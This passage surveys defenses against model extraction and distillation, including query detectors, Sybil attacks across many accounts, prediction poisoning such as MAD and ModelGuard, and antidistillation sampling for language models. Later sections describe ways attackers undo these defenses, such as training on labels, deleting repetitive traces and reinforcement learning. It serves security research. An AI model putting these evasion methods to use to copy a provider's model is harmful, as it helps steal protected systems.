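HODA, the detector built by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses versions of the target model saved at different stages of its training. The predicted label for a typical photograph settles early in training. Attack images tend to be harder, and their labels keep changing until late. HODA runs each query through 5 or 11 saved versions, records when the label settled, and compares the overall pattern across a customer's queries with the pattern for images from honest customers.

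With 11 versions of the model and 100 queries per customer, HODA detected every attack in the main tests at a false positive rate of 0.02%. It also detected Knockoff Nets on birds and Caltech256. It stores only 11 numbers per customer, whereas PRADA kept an average of 471 images after 500 queries. However, HODA needs 11 predictions for every query.

The results depend on honest customers sending images much like the target's training data and attackers having few or no such images. When the researchers let attackers mix in genuine images, HODA still detected most of the attackers but needed to observe more queries. The exception was Knockoff Nets on CIFAR10 with 90% genuine images, a mix that requires the attacker to send ten times as many queries.

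FDINet, from Yao and colleagues, compares the target's internal response to a query with its responses to typical training images of the predicted class. A small classifier then uses these differences to classify a batch of queries as an attack or normal use. With batches of 500 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of attack batches, depending on the task and the attack, and raised no false alarms. Like the filter for natural queries, it needs example images of what an attack might look like.

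### One attacker with many accounts

PRADA and HODA both keep a separate record for each account, so they are vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. In simulations by Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (*AI Model Extraction Attacks*, 2026), PRADA's detection rate fell to zero against such an attack.

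Owners could make extra accounts expensive. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, but this would shut out small honest customers. FDINet instead tries to detect colluding accounts, assuming that queries made by the same attack method produce similar internal responses. In a simulation with 100 accounts, Yao and colleagues identified colluding accounts with over 91% accuracy.

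In that test, however, each account sent 50,000 queries, as many as a whole Knockoff Nets attack. An attacker who split one attack across several accounts would send far fewer from each. The method also treats two accounts as colluding if a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. With few queries, such a test often misses real differences, so the method could link unrelated, honest customers.

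### A limit on what queries can reveal

Better statistics may not solve the problem. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines defenses that, like PRADA, try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who are reverse engineering the model.

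Karchmer proves that a defense cannot be both if a decision tree of polynomial size can compute the model, and the defense runs efficiently and meets a basic form of completeness. The proof also assumes that Learning Parity with Noise is hard. This is the problem of finding a secret string of bits from clues about whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, when some of the clues are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no fast method exists, and Karchmer assumes that even algorithms with much more than polynomial time, though less than exponential time, would fail.

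Under these assumptions, some attacks can learn the model with queries that get past any such defense. The result rules out a general guarantee for this class of models, but a detector may still catch the attacks that thieves use in practice. The result also covers only what a defender can infer from queries, and a company that sells access to a model can often see payment details and network addresses as well.

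### Detecting the distillation of language models

AI companies use this wider evidence against distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorized distillation, such as a company making a smaller version of its own model.

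Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so the scale of the operation is clear only when the accounts are considered together.

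Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of valuable abilities. In its example, an ordinary request for expert data analysis becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built classifiers for such patterns, along with tools that detect coordination between accounts and requests for step-by-step reasoning. It traced the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

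As evidence that detection works, Anthropic reports that it discovered the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and readers cannot infer how many campaigns it missed from the number it found. False alarms are possible here too, because a business that sorts 50,000 customer emails with the same instruction also sends repetitive prompts in bulk.

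OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defenses and accused DeepSeek of continuing to extract results from American models. Just Security, a law and national security site, quotes OpenAI's claim in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. These reports describe detected activity and do not measure how much OpenAI's defenses catch.

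The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory of September 2026 that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the companies had spread their activity across providers so that no single provider would see all of it. If this account is right, the providers' defenses had not prevented extraction on a very large scale.

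In testimony to the US Senate in April, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) cited publications by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on distillation. She said the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse in general had "mixed success", and pointed out that stricter prevention makes their products harder to access.

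## Prediction poisoning: altering answers to spoil the copy's training

Orekondy and colleagues named their prediction poisoning method MAD, for maximizing angular deviation. Because only attackers train on the answers, MAD looks for the limited change to each probability vector that would most misdirect a copy's training. It alters each answer separately, so splitting queries across many accounts does not help an attacker.

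### Turning the gradient

With cross-entropy loss, each training step moves the copy's parameters in the direction Gᵀy. Here y is the target's probability vector, and G is a matrix with one row per class. Each row gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that class more likely.

If the defender returns an altered vector ỹ, the copy moves along Gᵀỹ instead. MAD looks for the ỹ that makes the angle between the two directions as large as possible:

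maximize ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖², subject to Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε.

The altered vector must still consist of probabilities that add up to 1. The perturbation budget ε limits the total change. Its largest meaningful value is 2, the distance between two vectors that put all their probability on different classes.

The defender cannot see the attacker's copy, so it computes G on a stand-in model of its own. An untrained stand-in with random parameters worked better than a partly trained one, perhaps because a model that still makes large errors gives more useful gradients. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Orekondy and colleagues use a two-step shortcut:

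1. Try each answer that gives a single class a probability of 1, and keep the one whose gradient points furthest from the original. Call it y*.
2. Mix y* into the true answer until the budget runs out: ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α = min(1, ε/‖y − y*‖).

Suppose the true answer y is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the stand-in is a single layer that gives each class a probability of 1/3. The gradient then follows the answer minus the stand-in's output, which is (0.37, −0.13, −0.23). An answer of pure class 1 would turn the gradient by 9°, pure class 2 by 111° and pure class 3 by 129°. Class 3 turns it the most, so y* is (0, 0, 1), at a distance of 1.8 from y.

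| Budget ε | Mixing weight α | Answer returned | Turn of the gradient | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0° | Class 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | (0.51, 0.14, 0.35) | 44° | Class 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | (0.31, 0.09, 0.60) | 103° | Class 3 |

With a budget of 0.5, training still moves the copy in roughly the right direction, and an attacker who uses only the label is unaffected. With a budget of 1, the gradient turns by more than 90°, so a small training step makes the stand-in worse at predicting the true answer, but honest customers get the wrong label. A variant called MAD-argmax avoids this by considering only changes that keep the original label.

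The gradient turns less in a real network. On CIFAR10, a budget of 1 turned it by 24.9° on average, even when the defense used the copy's actual parameters to compute the change. The maximum budget of 2 turned it by 114.7° with those parameters and by 76.5° without them. At budgets an owner could tolerate, poisoning mostly slows the copy's learning and seldom reverses it.

### What the tests found

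Orekondy and colleagues defended their six targets against the four attacks of the undefended baseline, again with 50,000 queries each. These are the results they single out, with accuracies in per cent:

| Target and attack | Copy, no defense | Copy, MAD | Accuracy lost by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JB-top3 | 87.3 | 35.7 | Under 1 point |
| MNIST, Knockoff Nets | 99.1 | 69.8 | Under 1 point |
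| CUB200, Knockoff Nets | 65.1 | 41.9 | 2 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the defense multiplies the attacker's error rate by up to 85. In the table, the error rate of the Knockoff Nets copy of the digit classifier rises from 0.9% to 30.2%, a factor of about 34. The paper does not show which test gave 85, but it was presumably the same attack at a larger budget, since every other undefended copy already had an error rate above 10%, which could not rise 85-fold. On birds, the copy loses 23 points of accuracy, but its error rate rises by a factor of only 1.7, from 34.9% to 58.1%. The factor depends heavily on how good the undefended copy was, so the loss in points is a better guide.

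Other ways of altering answers did worse than MAD. Reverse sigmoid, a defense that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the top label but makes the other probabilities ambiguous, pushing the vector towards uniform. Reverse sigmoid and random noise each had to change the answers by about 1.5 to bring the MNIST copy below 80% accuracy, compared with 0.95 for MAD. Random noise strong enough to push a copy below 70% accuracy also lowered the target's accuracy by tens of points, while MAD lowered it by about one.

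MAD needs a separate gradient calculation for every class, so it slows down models with many classes. A digit prediction took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 0.9, and a Caltech256 prediction took 816 milliseconds instead of 5. Using a smaller stand-in model reduced the Caltech256 time to about 300 milliseconds.

### Discarding the probabilities

The best countermeasure Orekondy and colleagues found for an attacker was to ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. This largely undid reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax, in some cases restoring the copy's full original accuracy. Because an attacker can always do this, a defense that never changes the label cannot protect a model better than returning only labels, which gives almost no protection on CIFAR10.

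The full version of MAD still lowered the accuracy of a label-trained copy by 9 points, because it returns some wrong labels. These errors probably affect attackers more than honest customers, because a classifier tends to be less confident about unrelated photographs than about images like those it was trained on, and a less confident answer loses its label at a smaller budget. A completely confident answer keeps its label until the budget exceeds 1, while the answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) loses its label at 0.675. If this explanation is right, an attacker with suitable images would lose less accuracy, and an honest customer with an ambiguous eye scan would be among those who get a wrong label.

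Orekondy and colleagues also tried copies with different designs and other training algorithms. They sent each image several times, with and without random cropping and mirroring. None of this worked better than training on labels.

### Averaging and reconstruction

Repeated queries are more useful against random noise, because the attacker can average the answers. If the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer, the average of 100 answers to the same query has an error of only about 0.01. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, against an attacker with unlimited queries, a random change protects no better than a fixed change equal to its average. Noise that averages to zero only forces the attacker to make more queries. MAD with a fixed stand-in gives the same altered answer every time, so averaging doesn't remove the change.

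However, an attacker who knows a fixed rule can try to reverse it. In *D-DAE*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) developed an attack that learns to restore the clean answers before training the copy. An attacker who can run the defense on their own probability vectors can make as many pairs of clean and altered answers as this learning requires.

Tang and colleagues extend this idea in what they call the Bayes attack. The attacker applies the defense to every possible clean vector, finds those that would have produced the answer received, and averages them. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. Trying every vector is impossible in practice, so the researchers also built a version that searches a much smaller set.

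The ModelGuard defense has two versions, both of which keep the top label and limit the total change to ε. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who uses the answers more or less as received, and it moves probability from likely classes to unlikely ones. With ε = 0.5, it would change (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). An attacker who guesses the rule could move the 0.25 back to the first class.

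ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible reconstruction. For N queries and C classes, Tang and colleagues prove that the attacker's expected squared error is at least

(NC/2πe) · exp(2h/NC),

where h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the clean answers remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. The defense tries to make this minimum as high as possible. With a fixed rule, uncertainty remains only if many clean vectors lead to the same altered vector. Rounding does this on a small scale, since an answer of 0.62 could have been anything from 0.615 to 0.625.

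Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard-S outperformed earlier defenses against attackers who adapt. But it never changes the label, so attackers can get around it, too, by training on labels alone. At best, it gives honest customers approximate probabilities that are little more useful to an attacker than the labels.

### Poisoning only some of the queries

An owner can also alter answers only for queries that look suspicious. Adaptive Misinformation, a 2020 defense by Kariyappa and colleagues, does this for inputs that look different from the target's training data. Customers who send ordinary inputs still get unaltered answers, but the defense, like the image filters, misses a thief whose images resemble that data.

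Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, rank queries in almost the opposite order. They found that a classifier learns more from images near the centre of each class than from unusual ones, so they treat typical queries as the most revealing. QUEEN estimates how much of each class's central region the queries have covered, and blurs its answers until the total coverage passes a threshold. After that, it uses several stand-in models, trained on parts of the target's data, to produce answers meant to reverse the copy's gradient. Honest customers also send typical images, so the threshold has to allow for them.

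In the three-class example, the answer (0.15, 0.40, 0.45) would fully reverse the gradient, turning it by 180°, with a total change of 1.1. MAD's shortcut, which mixes in only one class, would turn it by about 109° with the same total change. Both answers have the wrong label. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report better protection than earlier defenses with a relatively small loss of accuracy. Their tests included D-DAE and the partial Bayes attack.

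### Antidistillation sampling

Someone who distills a language model usually sees only its text, so the defender has to poison the text itself. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. These traces are valuable training material because they show the method as well as the answer.

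The method changes the probabilities from which the target picks each token. It uses a stand-in with parameters θ and the gradient g of its loss on some task, such as solving mathematics problems. Moving the parameters a small step s along g makes the stand-in slightly worse at the task. The defender then compares the two versions for every possible next token t:

Δ(t) = [log p(t; θ + s·g) − log p(t; θ)] / s.

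If Δ is positive, the worsened version finds the token more likely than the original does, and training on that token would push the stand-in towards worse performance. The target picks tokens with probability proportional to

exp(log p_target(t)/τ + λΔ(t)),

where τ is the usual setting for randomness, called temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose τ is 1 and the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. The defender calculates g once and then runs both versions of the stand-in for every token.

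Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter target and a 3-billion-parameter copy from a different model family than the stand-in. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse for training. They had to raise the temperature until the target's accuracy fell to 20% before distillation made the copy worse. With antidistillation sampling, the target still reached 70% when distillation had that effect.

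The defense can also make the model's reasoning harder to follow. In a sample from a setting with 82% target accuracy, the reasoning reads normally until the model twice calls the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". In another sample, at 71%, the model starts by repeating the word "fiber" several times and refusing to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, also found correct answers after incoherent or mixed-language reasoning. Accuracy alone therefore understates the harm to customers who want to follow the reasoning.

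### Copies that recover

The original tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the attacker adapt by estimating how much each trace would help the copy and giving the most helpful ones more weight. They also tested a cheaper defense, Product-of-Experts, which blends the target's token probabilities with those of a weaker stand-in. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with accuracies in per cent:

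| Defense | Target | Copy, equal weights | Copy, adapted weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to lower the copy's score by 23 points, but against the adaptive attacker the drop is only 5 points, about the same as the target's own loss. Product-of-Experts does slightly better against that attacker, and its traces were easier to check. The attacker in this test sent no extra queries and did not edit the traces, so a more determined one could probably recover more of the lost points.

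In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tried even simpler countermeasures. Poisoned traces often repeat themselves, and deleting the repetitions was enough to make distillation worthwhile again at every setting where the target kept at least 70% accuracy. At the three mildest settings, an attacker who also sent twice as many queries, asking again after wrong answers, recovered almost all of the copy's lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers would also ask again after a wrong answer. A defense that makes the target less accurate thus gives everyone a reason to send more queries, and the owner can hardly block the extra queries from attackers alone.

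Attackers can also keep training the copy after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained their copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the successful attempts. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cost the target 10%, 30% and 86% of its original accuracy. After the extra training, copies poisoned at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as an unpoisoned copy, and better than a model that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the target's answers had become very poor training data for any model.

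This experiment used a copy with only half a billion parameters and covered only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to large commercial models. But the argument behind it is fairly general. Distillation only has to show the copy some approaches that work, and reinforcement learning can then make it use them reliably. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defense applied to single answers can prevent this while keeping the answers useful to honest customers.

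### Cheaper and more selective defenses

More recent methods try to reduce these drawbacks. Dao and colleagues train a small add-on to the target, so they need the stand-in only during training, not for every token. The add-on shifts probability among tokens that are already likely, to keep the text fluent, and the owner can adjust its strength without retraining. They report that it makes copies substantially worse while keeping the target's performance close to the original. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead proposes rewriting the traces after the target has produced them, although Allouah and colleagues found that such rewriting can significantly reduce the traces' quality.

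Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of the model's reasoning and try to keep the answer correct. They add a precomputed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes the model write in dense jargon, for example, or begin with a wrong approach and then correct itself. They vary the style from request to request so that an attacker cannot easily learn to remove it. In their tests, this method consistently made copies worse and added little to the running time.

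Only customers flagged by a detector receive the altered style. An honest customer flagged by mistake would usually still get a correct answer, which is a milder penalty than being blocked or receiving a wrong label. But Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that the owner has a working detector, and a thief who evades it gets the original text.
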